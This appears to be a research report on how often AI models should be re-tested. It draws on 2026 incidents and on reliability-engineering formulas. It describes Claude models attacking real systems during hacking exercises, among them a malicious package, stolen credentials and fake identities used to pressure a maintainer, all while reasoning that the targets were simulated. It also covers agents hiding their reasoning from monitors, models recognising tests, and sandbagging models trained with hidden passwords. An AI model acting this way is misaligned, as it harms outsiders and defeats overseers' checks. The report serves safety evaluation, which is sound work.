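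### Claude's attacks on real systems during tests, 2026

Several incidents in 2026 happened during testing. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) lists cases involving models from Meta and Google, in addition to the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic has published some of the most detailed accounts.

On 30 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. It later found a fourth. Each model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise and had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access. But a configuration error had left the exercises, all built by the same outside partner, connected to the internet.

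In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the exercise's fictional target. An internal research model broke into third-party accounts but stopped after identifying them as real.

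These incidents took much longer to discover than the ones in ChatGPT and Grok. The earliest of the first three happened in April, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), and two of the affected organisations had not noticed anything. The fourth happened in January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 transcripts missed it, and the company found it about seven months later, in August, while collecting transcripts for METR to review. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

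Anthropic therefore had the evidence in its own files for months. Running the exercises again would only have added more unread transcripts. A quarterly search of the existing transcripts could have found the January case by April, and might have led Anthropic to disconnect the exercises from the internet before some of the later attacks. Checking whether the exercises could reach the internet would have been even quicker.

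### Claude Mythos 5 at the UK AI Security Institute, July 2026

AISI had a similar incident that month with Mythos 5, which Anthropic had already deployed in June 2026. Access was limited to an invitation-only programme for defensive security work, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, while the public could use Fable 5, a version with more safeguards.

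Earlier assessments had given little warning. In behaviour tests at release, Anthropic found Mythos 5 roughly comparable to Opus 4.8, an earlier model. Anthropic had seen some reckless behaviour in Mythos 5's predecessor, Mythos Preview, but later acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of anything this severe. It had never tested models on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real.

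UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a problem with Mythos 5 that AISI found while comparing two simulated networks it uses to test hacking ability, not while re-evaluating the model. AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, having deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' filters against hacking. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Nine of those runs involved Mythos 5 and one involved GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst, Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer. A human maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no resulting harm.

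The behaviour began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team stopped every run within an hour of the alert. It had no real-time monitoring designed for the evaluation, which could have alerted the team sooner.

AISI's account gives an unusually clear example of an outdated safety judgement. AISI had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier generations of models, and it admits that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. It should have reconsidered each time a stronger model arrived, regardless of when the last review took place.

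#### What the replays found

Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the incident in a simulator without internet access. They took the summary that Mythos 5 had written of its own work just before the attack, and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Given about four of these, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack was harmful and outside its task. But it went ahead with the attack in every run, even with all 16. When the summary also contained a section with instructions not to attack, it went ahead in 3 of 25 runs.

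A developer who re-tested Mythos 5 by asking whether such attacks were acceptable would therefore have got reassuring answers. Finding the problem required giving the model a long, difficult task and recording what it did.

AISI also built a broader test of 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with an opportunity to attack an unrelated software project. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider:

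| Model | Developer | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |

Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8, which had looked roughly comparable at release, differ greatly here. Some of the difference may come from the set-up, because Opus 4.8 ran out of context in 153 of its 200 runs and might have done worse with more context. GPT-6 Astra had never gone beyond its permitted target in OpenAI's tests, but it did so in about a third of AISI's runs. That result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs Astra's reasoning included a statement that its tool results were fabricated.

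GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than it looks because its stated reasons for holding back were mostly practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. A better scaffold could remove those obstacles and make GPT-5.5's result obsolete without any change to its weights.

Anthropic's separate review, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The company had already built a simulated exercise modelled on its own incidents, in which Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. AISI's figures for those two newer models were 1% or less. The exercises and their definitions of harm differ, but the gap is so wide that neither set of figures can be taken to show how the models behave in general.

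Both organisations found the newer Claude models did better, but they are less sure why. Anthropic thinks changes in training may explain some of the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues could not rule out that the newer models had simply become better at recognising alignment tests.

The incident also affected later testing. Anthropic paused some external hacking evaluations and did not give AISI access to the model's successor, Mythos 5.1, before its release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Tighter security was a reasonable response, but it meant Mythos 5.1 reached customers without a check by the institute that had found the problem.

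### Would a schedule have helped?

| Incident | What changed | Began | Noticed | Ended or fixed | Would a test every three or six months have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o sycophancy | Weights, after several training changes | 24 April 2025 | By 27 April, by OpenAI from early use and feedback | Rollback on 28–29 April | Very unlikely |
| Grok on South Africa | System prompt | 14 May 2025 | Same day, by users | Within about a day | Very unlikely |
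| Grok's antisemitic replies | Code that supplied old instructions | 7 July 2025 | Next morning, by users and xAI | After 16 hours | Very unlikely |
| Claude serving faults | Routing, chip settings and token selection | 5 and 25 August 2025 | Late August, after user complaints | 2–18 September | Only with luck and a more sensitive test |
| Espionage with Claude Code | Users and their scaffold | By mid-September 2025 | Mid-September, by Anthropic | Over about ten days | No, but a safeguard test might have found the weakness |
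| Claude in misconfigured exercises | Test environments left open to the internet | January 2026 | July and August 2026, by Anthropic's search of transcripts | After discovery | Yes, if it included reading transcripts |
| Mythos 5 at AISI | A more capable model under an old internet rule | 25 July 2026 | 28 July, by AISI's security monitoring | Within an hour of the alert | Only with a new kind of test |

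The GPT-4o update and both Grok failures were too short-lived for full assessments at any realistic interval to catch them reliably. Even monthly assessments would have had less than a one-in-five chance of overlapping with the longest of the three. A light check on every change, repeated on the live system in the following hours, would have had a much better chance of catching them, but only if it covered behaviour that nobody had thought of as a safety risk.

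The clearest example of a lasting fault is that Anthropic's filters were off for its contractors for 11 months. The February Risk Report missed this, but sending a few forbidden requests through the contractors' system would probably have revealed it in minutes.

Mythos 5's willingness to attack outsiders was also a lasting problem, presumably present at release. Anthropic could have repeated its release tests every week and got the same reassuring result each time. Testing more often helps with such a problem only if testers add something new each round. Incidents at other developers are a good source of new tests. Anthropic has since added a misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution to its pre-release tests, and other developers could do the same without waiting for an incident of their own.

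In the espionage campaign, attackers misused a product that had not changed. Testing Claude more often might have made it harder to misuse, but only someone watching how customers used it could have found the attackers.

In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, draws on Anthropic's experience with the earlier Mythos Preview to argue that testing before release is still necessary but can no longer be the main means of control. It would give more weight to staged deployment, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation. The short-lived failures support this view. The missing filters are a reason for caution about relying on live protections, because a company can also fail to check them.

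### Who noticed, and how quickly

No scheduled re-evaluation found the problem in any of the cases in the table. How quickly people noticed depended mostly on how visible the failure was. Grok posted in public, so users spotted its strange replies within hours. OpenAI took about three days to recognise sycophancy, which is easier to miss in a single private conversation. Anthropic took about three weeks to notice the serving faults, because each user saw only a few bad answers and couldn't tell whether that was just bad luck.

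Discovery could take much longer when there is no user to complain. The January break-in went unnoticed for about seven months. Missing filters are even less likely to draw a complaint, because a contractor who never asks for anything dangerous would see no difference.

The people affected sometimes noticed first. The maintainer whom Mythos 5 targeted refused its code before AISI's alarm went off, or at least without any help from it. Anthropic also cites a case outside testing where a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library, rejected an autonomous agent's code. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind, so he could find out without a monitoring system. But two of the organisations that Claude broke into were unaware of it, so a developer can't rely on victims to report what its models do.

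Automated monitoring had mixed results. AISI's alarm went off because the agent used Tor, and an agent on an ordinary connection might have continued for longer. Anthropic tested its newer monitors on its own incidents and found that the ones that block actions in real time reliably caught the behaviour. A monitor that reviewed the models' written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the targets were simulated.

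A developer loses little by waiting longer between full assessments when users or victims would quickly notice a failure, provided that someone reads their complaints. Scheduled tests are most valuable for failures that nobody outside the developer would see, such as a disabled filter or a dangerous ability that no customer has yet tried to use.

### Why published incidents are a biased sample

The number of known incidents depends on how hard people look for them, and the cluster of cases from summer 2026 is partly a result of more searching. Anthropic gradually widened its search to hundreds of millions of transcripts, and AISI had scanned around 40,000 past transcripts for similar behaviour by the time of iTnews's report. A company that never searches its logs would seem to have a better record than either of them. The January break-in would not appear in any list made in July.

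The sample also leaves out many faults that testing caught. When an evaluation finds a fault before release, the developer usually fixes it and nobody calls it an incident. AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5, for example, appeared as a test result, although attackers could have found the same weakness later. The table therefore does not show that scheduled tests are useless. They may be absent from the list of discoveries partly because few companies repeated full assessments on a fixed schedule, and because companies rarely publish what those assessments find.

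Published durations are unreliable for a similar reason. Quick, obvious failures are easy to find and date, while a slow one may still be going on. The average duration in the table is therefore probably too short, and a developer who used it to choose a re-evaluation interval would be planning for the failures that were easiest to see. For misuse, often only the detection date is known with confidence, and the attackers may have started much earlier.

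The explanation for an incident can also change. In July 2026, Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures and said that Claude had apparently believed its targets were part of a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. This changes what to test again, because an operational failure calls for a check of the network settings, but if the reasoning was biased, every similar model needs new behaviour tests.

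Finally, these reports rarely include enough information to calculate a failure rate. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, but the runs had open internet access and no hacking filters, and a faulty prompt made some tasks look impossible. AISI says it can't tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. Companies seldom publish the number of failures in ordinary use or the number of conversations in which one could have happened. Developers can use the published incidents to decide what to test for, but not how often to test, because that requires a failure rate.

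## How to calculate an interval

How long a developer can wait between tests depends on what could go wrong in that time. The model's usable ability might grow past the capability threshold, or a fault might appear and go unnoticed. These risks need separate calculations because the developer can measure the margin that growing ability uses up, but a fault such as a disabled filter gives no warning before it appears.

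Engineers have worked on both problems for decades. In the 1960s, Barlow, Hunter and Proschan studied how often to inspect a system if only an inspection can reveal that it has failed. Nowlan and Heap (1978), in *Reliability-Centered Maintenance*, set out a way to plan the upkeep of complex equipment that several armed forces still use. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has formulas for proof tests, which are periodic tests of equipment that normally sits idle, such as an emergency shutdown valve. A related standard for the process industry requires operators to base the frequency of proof tests on such a calculation, according to Risknowlogy's *How to decide the proof test frequency?*

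All the inputs in the examples below are illustrative. Nobody has measured most of them for a deployed AI model, so the results show how the methods work and aren't recommended intervals.

### Method one: growing capability

This method estimates how soon a model could reach the capability threshold and subtracts the time the developer needs to respond:

T = (M − E) / g − L

- T is the interval, in months.
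- M is the safety margin, in doublings of ability.
- E is the measurement error, also in doublings. It is the amount by which the model's real ability might exceed the measured one.
- g is the growth rate, in doublings per month.
- L is the number of months it takes to run the next assessment and put stronger safeguards in place.

Suppose a model has a measured time horizon of two hours and the threshold is eight hours, a margin of two doublings. The developer thinks the true horizon could be half a doubling higher, which reduces the margin to 1.5 doublings. Also suppose that the time horizon doubles every six months, and that testing and responding take two months. The model would then reach the threshold in nine months, and subtracting the two months leaves an interval of seven months.

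The result is sensitive to every input:

| Input changed | Interval |
|---|---|
| None | 7 months |
| Testing and responding take four months | 5 months |
| Ability doubles every 3.6 months, as on METR's tasks | 3.4 months |
| Error is 1.2 doublings, a factor of 2.3 | 2.8 months |
| Margin is one doubling | 1 month |

Halving the margin cuts the interval from seven months to one because the error and the response time stay the same. If the calculated interval is zero or negative, the developer cannot wait and should treat the model as if it might already have crossed the threshold.

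METR's figure of 3.6 months suits forecasts about new models, but for a model with fixed weights, g includes only gains from better elicitation. Those gains can come all at once. For instance, the sixfold gain AISI got from a larger token budget would exceed the whole margin in the example. A developer that hasn't tested with a large budget should therefore include the possible gain in E. If g is close to zero, the formula sets no practical limit, and the developer has to base the interval on the risk of hidden faults.

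The formula also works in reverse, to set the kind of alert threshold that Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes. With six months between assessments and the other inputs unchanged, the alert threshold has to be g(T + L) + E, or about 1.8 doublings, below the dangerous level. If the dangerous level is a horizon of eight hours, the alert threshold is about 2 hours 15 minutes.

#### Allowing for a bad assessment

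The seven-month interval relies on one accurate assessment at its end. If the testers underestimate the model then, nobody will test it again before it could cross the threshold.

Reliability-centred maintenance deals with the same problem in aircraft. A crack is usually detectable for some time before the part breaks, and engineers call this warning period the P-F interval, from potential failure to functional failure. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JAP(D) 100C-22*, a maintenance manual for military aircraft, requires the time between inspections to be shorter than the shortest likely warning period, and less than half of it if a failure could affect safety or the environment. In the AI example, the warning period is nine months, so evaluations would have to be less than four and a half months apart.

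A 2005 manual from NAVAIR, the US Navy's aviation command, gives a more exact version. The engineer subtracts the time needed to fix the problem from the warning period, then divides the remainder by n, the number of inspections to be made in that time, to get the interval. If each inspection has a chance θ of finding the problem, the chance that all n miss it is (1 − θ)ⁿ, and the engineer chooses n to make this acceptably small.

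If each assessment has a 90% chance of recognising that the model is approaching the threshold, and the developer accepts a 1% chance of missing it, n is two. Seven months divided by two gives an assessment every three and a half months. NAVAIR subtracts the fixing time only if the equipment will stay in unrestricted use while awaiting repair. Similarly, a developer that can limit access to its model within a day could use a smaller L.

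The Ministry of Defence insists on using the shortest likely warning period. This is worth copying too, by using the fastest plausible growth rate rather than the best guess. If ability probably doubles every six months but could double every four, the nine months become six.

### Method two: hidden faults

Some faults give no warning. Someone may switch off a filter, or attackers may find a jailbreak that nobody at the company knows about. A fault is disqualifying if the developer would not have approved the model had it known. The average share of time that a model spends with an undetected disqualifying fault is roughly:

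U = rT / 2

- U is the share of time with an undetected fault.
- r is the rate at which disqualifying faults arise, per month.
- T is the interval between tests, in months.

The chance that a fault arises during one interval is about rT. A fault is equally likely to arise on any day, so it lasts T/2 on average before the next test finds it. Multiplying the two gives an expected rT²/2 months of undetected fault per interval, and dividing by T gives rT/2, the expected fraction of time with an undetected fault. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, get the same result by averaging the probability of failure over the interval. They assume that the fault rate is constant and that each test restores the system to as-good-as-new condition.

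Suppose faults arise at 2% a month, or about one every 50 months, and the developer will accept having an undetected fault 3% of the time. Rearranging the approximation gives T = 2U/r, which is 6% divided by 2% a month, or three months. At that interval, the exact formula gives 2.9% of the time with an undetected fault. The Ministry of Defence uses the same approximation for emergency equipment, but only for shares of up to 5%, because it becomes less accurate above that.

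The 3% is an average. The chance of an undetected fault is close to zero just after a clean test and about 6% just before the next one. A developer that wants to stay below 3% at all times needs to test every month and a half. The same choice affects engineering intervals, as in an example from Berneski's *Deriving Task Periodicities Within Reliability Centered Maintenance (RCM)*, where a switch fails once in 15,000 hours on average and needs to be 95% reliable. Berneski's formula applies the 95% to the end of the interval and requires a test every 769 hours. The Ministry of Defence applies the target to the average, which would allow 1,500 hours between tests.

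#### Monitoring and repair time

If monitoring promptly catches half of the faults, only the other half stay hidden until a test. The rate of hidden faults falls from 2% to 1% a month, and T doubles to six months.

IEC 61508 makes the same distinction. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (The 61508 Association, 2024) uses separate rates for dangerous failures that the equipment's own diagnostics detect and those that stay undetected until a proof test. Detected failures still add to the risk because the system isn't protecting anyone until somebody repairs it.

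How quickly monitoring catches faults therefore matters. Anthropic took about three weeks to notice its serving faults in 2025. If monitoring caught half of all faults but took three weeks each time, those faults alone would use up 0.7 percentage points of the 3%, shortening the interval from six months to about four and a half.

Repairs also take time. Anthropic needed about two more weeks to fix its routing error on every platform. If every fault in the original example took two weeks to fix while the model stayed in use, repairs would account for one percentage point of the 3%, and T without monitoring would fall from three months to two.

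#### Choosing the limit

A developer can't judge a 3% limit without knowing how often a fault would matter. A disabled filter does harm only when someone asks for something it should have blocked. For the same reason, the Ministry of Defence has a second formula for backup systems that also uses the failure rate of the equipment they protect. In its example, the main system for lowering an aircraft's wheels fails once in 30,000 flying hours, and the emergency system fails no more than once in 60,000. To keep the risk of both failing to one in a million, the crew must test the emergency system every 3,600 hours.

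For an AI filter, the developer can estimate how many dangerous requests will get through by multiplying U by the number that only the filter would stop. If U is 3% and one such request arrives every ten months, the filter lets one through about every 28 years. If ten arrive each month, it lets one through about every three months. That rate might be unacceptable for help with biological weapons but tolerable for spam.

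Proof testing is also less useful when requests are frequent, because it is meant to find a fault before a real emergency exposes it. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from the UK's workplace safety regulator (HSE), limits the formula to equipment that people need no more than once a year. It adds a rule of thumb that the demand rate multiplied by the test interval should be well below one. With ten dangerous requests a month and a three-month interval, the product is 30. Attackers would almost certainly find the missing filter before the testers did, so a popular model needs hourly or daily automated checks. The longer interval is suitable only for faults that people rarely encounter.

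### The cheapest interval

Some faults are costly but not catastrophic. In such cases the developer may prefer to minimise the total cost of testing and harm, rather than keep the undetected share below a fixed limit. If each test costs C, and an undetected fault does h of harm per month, the average monthly cost is:

C/T + hrT/2

Testing less often lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest where its derivative with respect to T is zero, so −C/T² + hr/2 = 0, which gives:

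T = √(2C / (rh))

At the cheapest interval, the developer spends as much on tests as it loses to undetected faults. For example, if a test costs $90,000, an undetected fault does $1 million of harm a month, and faults arise at 2% a month, the cheapest interval is √(2 × $90,000 ÷ (0.02 × $1 million)) = √9, or three months. Tests and undetected faults then each cost $30,000 a month on average.

If monitoring promptly catches half the faults, r halves and the interval grows by a factor of the square root of two, to about 4.2 months. Under the fixed limit, the same monitoring doubled the interval.

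The difference comes from how the developer uses the benefit of monitoring. Under a fixed limit, it uses all of the benefit to wait longer between tests, so the share of time with an undetected fault stays at 3%. If it minimises total cost, it uses part of the benefit to test less often and part to reduce harm, so the share falls to 2.1%. A developer that says monitoring justifies doubling its interval is therefore assuming that the old level of risk was acceptable. If it wants the lowest total cost, it can justify an interval about 40% longer.

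Barlow, Hunter and Proschan's exact method finds the date of the first inspection by trial and error and is laborious. In *Inspection policies*, Kaio and Osaki (1988) compared it with simpler methods, including their own, which reduces to the square-root formula when the failure rate is constant. In their test case, the failure rate rose with age, and the simpler method's schedule cost less than 0.5% more than the best one. They concluded that an inspector might as well use whichever method is easiest.

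The formula also tolerates inaccurate inputs. If the real harm is four times the developer's estimate, the calculated interval will be twice as long as it should be, but the total cost will be only 25% higher than the minimum. This tolerance is useful because estimates of harm from AI could easily be wrong by a factor of four.

But a cost formula is unsuitable for severe risks. NAVAIR requires maintenance of safety-critical parts to reduce the probability of failure to an acceptable level regardless of cost, and uses cost formulas only for other parts. AI developers could similarly apply a fixed risk limit to dangerous capabilities and their safeguards, and use the cost formula for problems like flattery or bad formatting.

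### Tests that miss faults

So far, every test has found every fault. Suppose instead that a test has sensitivity s, which is the chance that it finds a fault that is present, and that each miss is independent of the last. A fault then goes undetected for an average of:

T(1/s − 1/2)

On average, the next test comes half an interval after the fault arises. If each test detects the fault with probability s, finding it takes an average of 1/s tests, which adds 1/s − 1 intervals after the first test. The average delay is therefore 1/s − 1/2 intervals. Kaio and Osaki's model of imperfect inspections has an equivalent factor.

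A perfect test leaves a fault undetected for half an interval. A test that finds half the faults leaves them undetected for one and a half intervals, three times as long. To stay within the 3% limit in the example, a developer would have to test every two months if the test finds 80% of faults, or every month if it finds 50%.

Sampling can cause random misses. If a model misbehaves in one run out of a hundred, a short test may miss the problem one time and find it the next. More runs or more frequent tests would solve this.

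Repeating a test doesn't help if it systematically misses a fault. If a model misbehaves only when asked about fishing trips, a test set with no prompts about fishing trips will not reveal the fault, even if the developer runs the test every day. NAVAIR's calculation of n fails for the same reason. If testers leave out a basic elicitation technique, as Anthropic's did in some early evaluations, a second assessment by the same method will probably underestimate the model's capabilities again.

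HSE gives the example of a valve that has to close in an emergency. With only a full test every four years, the average chance that it won't work is 3.2%. Adding a partial test every three months, in which operators move the valve part of the way, reduces the chance to 1.5%. Doing the partial test every hour would only reduce it to 1.4%, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from failures that the partial test can't detect.

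Faults that no test can find accumulate for as long as the system is in use. Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg due to changes during the operational lifetime* therefore uses the test interval for detectable failures and the whole lifetime for the rest. In the AI example, suppose a fifth of the faults are undetectable and the model stays in use for two years. Those faults alone produce an average undetected share of 4.8%, so no test interval can meet the 3% limit.

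This calculation supports combining light checks with full assessments. Suppose light checks find four fifths of the faults, and a full assessment every six months finds the rest. The faults found only by full assessments contribute 1.2 percentage points, which leaves 1.8 for the faults that light checks find. Light checks about every ten weeks would then meet the limit. In the earlier capability example, a full assessment every six months would also be frequent enough if the developer trusted a single assessment.

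A developer can plant faults to find out whether its tests miss them at random or miss the same ones every time. It might prepare 20 altered versions of the system, such as one without a filter or one fine-tuned to misbehave on certain subjects, and run the usual tests on each version five times. If the tests find half the faults on average and the misses are random, nearly every planted fault should turn up at least once. If only the same ten turn up every time, the developer needs different tests.

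### What a clean record can support

Developers often observe no failures, so they need to know how high the failure rate could still be. By the rule of three, if n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. This limit is the failure rate p at which n trials would still have a 5% chance of producing no failures. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a p of about 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends the rule for samples of more than 30.

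A model that completes 300 runs without a failure could still fail in up to 1% of similar runs. This estimate holds only if the runs are independent and resemble the use that matters. Sending one prompt 300 times provides little evidence about other prompts, and even 300 varied tests may provide little evidence about real use if the model detects that they are tests.

The same rule can put an upper limit on r, using months of operation instead of trials. If one model has passed four quarterly assessments in a row, its 12 clean months rule out only fault rates above about 25% a month. At that rate, the 3% limit would require weekly tests. To support the example's rate of 2% a month, a developer would need 150 clean months, perhaps from ten similar models over 15 months.

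This reading is deliberately pessimistic, and the true rate may be far lower, but four clean results from one model are very weak evidence for a longer interval. A developer that wants to rely on a low fault rate needs records from many models or another kind of evidence.

The Ministry of Defence is less cautious. In its manual's example, 50 aircraft flew a total of 60,000 hours in four years without a failure of the emergency system for lowering the wheels. The Ministry counts this as one failure, so it assumes a third of the failure rate that the rule of three would give. For 98% availability, its formula allows 2,400 hours between tests, compared with 800 hours under the rule of three.

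A lack of recorded problems means little if the search for them was weak. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises researchers who find no side effects to ask how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the trial followed, and for how long. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* adds that regulatory guidance advises drug companies against calculating how common a side effect is from voluntary reports. AI companies should be similarly careful with user complaints, because many people who see a fault will never report it.

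NAVAIR also warns that when engineers replace a safety-critical part at a set age, the absence of failures before that age doesn't justify raising it. The limit was supposed to be well below the age at which parts fail, so raising it only reduces the safety margin. Similarly, a developer whose model has never come close to a threshold at its regular assessments can't conclude from this alone that the assessments are too frequent.

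### Where the engineering analogy fails

The engineers' formulas work only if the fault rate is known and fairly stable. Aircraft fleets supply thousands of hours of records on nearly identical parts, yet the Ministry of Defence warns that equipment rarely achieves the reliability its designers predicted. AI developers have a few models, each different from the one before, and change them every few weeks, so a fault rate from last year may not apply to the current model.

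The rate is also unlikely to be constant. In the aircraft research that the Ministry of Defence cites, failure rates most often started high and later levelled off. AI systems may behave similarly after each change. The GPT-4o and Grok failures all began with an update. If r is four times higher in the month after a change, tests that month should be four times as frequent under the fixed limit and twice as frequent under the cost formula. This is another reason to test when something changes rather than rely on an average rate.

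Software also fails differently from a valve. A valve can work at first and break later, which is what r measures. A fixed set of weights doesn't wear out, and many of its faults are there from the start. *Inspection policies* and IEC 61508's formulas don't help estimate how long such a fault will stay hidden from tests that can't detect it. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd*, a chapter on software safety, describes IEC 61508's average as meant mainly for hardware. For software that acts on demand, it suggests a failure probability that doesn't change with use. For AI, r should therefore count only new faults, such as those caused by updates, switched-off safeguards or new jailbreaks.

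Attackers are a bigger problem because the calculation for a backup system assumes that the main system doesn't fail more often when the backup is broken. Once someone finds a working jailbreak, other people learn about it and try it, so dangerous requests may multiply just when the safeguard has stopped working. In the earlier example, the filter faced one dangerous request every ten months. If a published jailbreak raised that to 100 a month, the estimate of one success in 28 years would no longer hold. Attackers may also learn when the developer tests, so it makes sense to vary the dates of some light checks.

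Finally, both the average share and the cost formula treat harm as proportional to how long a fault lasts. That is reasonable if the fault only makes a chatbot annoying, but not if one successful request could help someone build a weapon, or if an attacker could copy the model's weights in an afternoon. If a disqualifying fault has a 2% chance of appearing each month, the chance of at least one in a year is about 21%, whether the developer tests every week or every six months, because testing only shortens the exposure. Where the harm would be fast and irreversible, a developer needs a wider safety margin, several independent safeguards and tests before each change takes effect. It shouldn't use either method to argue that a fault lasting a few weeks would be acceptable.

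## What interpretability can add to behavioural tests

A behavioural test can miss the same fault every time if the model recognises the test and behaves better because of it. Apollo Research (2026) argues that this problem is harder to spot in more capable models, because they are likely to be better at hiding that they have recognised a test.

Interpretability, the study of a model's internal activity, might supply evidence that doesn't fully share this weakness.

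### How often models recognise tests

Recent models often consider whether they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of runs. Anthropic instead measures how far recognising a test affected what the model did. An AI investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from the company's automated behaviour audit, and an AI judge then scores the effect. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gathers the results from the system card that Anthropic published with Mythos 5.2.

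| Model | Tester | What the tester counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2, before release | AISI | Runs of one test in which the model considered that it might be in an evaluation | 96% |
| Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic | Audit transcripts in which internal activity linked test recognition to a choice | 43% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Same | 36% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | Same | 35% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | Same | 32% |
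| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Transcripts in which the model privately considered that it might be in a test | 29% |

The rows from 43% to 32% are comparable with each other, but the first and last rows use different definitions and tests. Even within one audit, the share can depend on how the testers count conversations. Some automated auditors rewind a conversation and try a different line when the model remarks that it looks like a test, so the share will be lower if the testers count only the final version of each conversation.

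Mythos Preview's suspicion also depended on the type of scenario. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that it rose sharply in scenarios about resisting shutdown, working with high autonomy and discovering unethical information. These tests are among the most important for assessing the risk of losing control of a model.

### Why recognition doesn't prove altered behaviour

None of these figures shows what the models would have done if they hadn't suspected a test. A model can raise the possibility and dismiss it, or conclude that it is being tested and do exactly what it would have done anyway. Anthropic asks for the second response in its document on how Claude should behave, and cheema calls it evaluation invariance.

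Anthropic's 43% comes closer to showing an effect, because it includes only transcripts in which internal activity connected the suspicion to a concrete choice. But the choice might be trivial, and the score doesn't show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result. cheema mainly objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size, so readers can't tell how much to discount the other results.

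The effect can go in either direction. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, says OpenAI found that its agents wrote down much less of their reasoning when it told them a monitor was watching, which made them harder to check. By contrast, Mythos 5 attacked a real software maintainer after reasoning that its targets were part of a simulation, so believing it was in a test may have made its behaviour worse.

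Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Mythos 5's justifications for believing it was in a simulation were invalid, and a model that can wrongly conclude that a real person is simulated could do so again outside a test. Good behaviour is weaker evidence when the model suspects a test, because it may have behaved well only for that reason.

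### Probes

As a model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers for every token. Researchers call this list an activation. A probe is a small classifier that looks for one concept in it, such as deception or test recognition. A tester could build and use one as follows:

1. Collect examples that differ in the concept, such as honest and deceptive answers, or test prompts and real requests.
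2. Run the model on them and record the activation h at a chosen layer.
3. Find a list of weights w and a constant b that make the score w·h + b high for one group and low for the other.
4. Set an alarm level on fresh examples, for instance the score that only 1% of ordinary conversations exceed.
5. At re-evaluation, run the same tasks on the new version and compare the share of alarms with last time's.

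If the share hasn't risen, this supports a narrow version of the claim that nothing relevant has changed, namely that the model shows no more signs of, for example, deception than it did at the last assessment. This evidence covers only the concepts that somebody has built a probe for.

The probe also has to work on the new version. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) cites research showing that fine-tuned models stay close to the originals and that some internal directions persist after fine-tuning. An old probe may therefore still work after a small update, but the tester should check it on examples with known answers before relying on a low alarm rate.

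#### AISI's trial of sandbagging detection

The most demanding public trial of probes so far concerns sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging. The red team trained two of the models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a hidden password. One did this on many tasks and the other only on hacking challenges. The remaining three were benign, but the red team had given two of them odd habits to cause false alarms.

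In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use deception probes. It classified one of the five models correctly. It called all three benign models sandbaggers with more than 90% confidence, and the only model it judged fit to deploy was sandbagging.

The probes correctly indicated deception in one of the sandbagging models across many tasks, and relying on them would have somewhat improved the blue team's predictions. But they also raised false alarms on models that used a lot of double negatives. The red team had planted this habit because it had seen double negatives set off deception probes before. The blue team found the scores hard to interpret and calibrate, and didn't trust them enough to override its reading of the transcripts.

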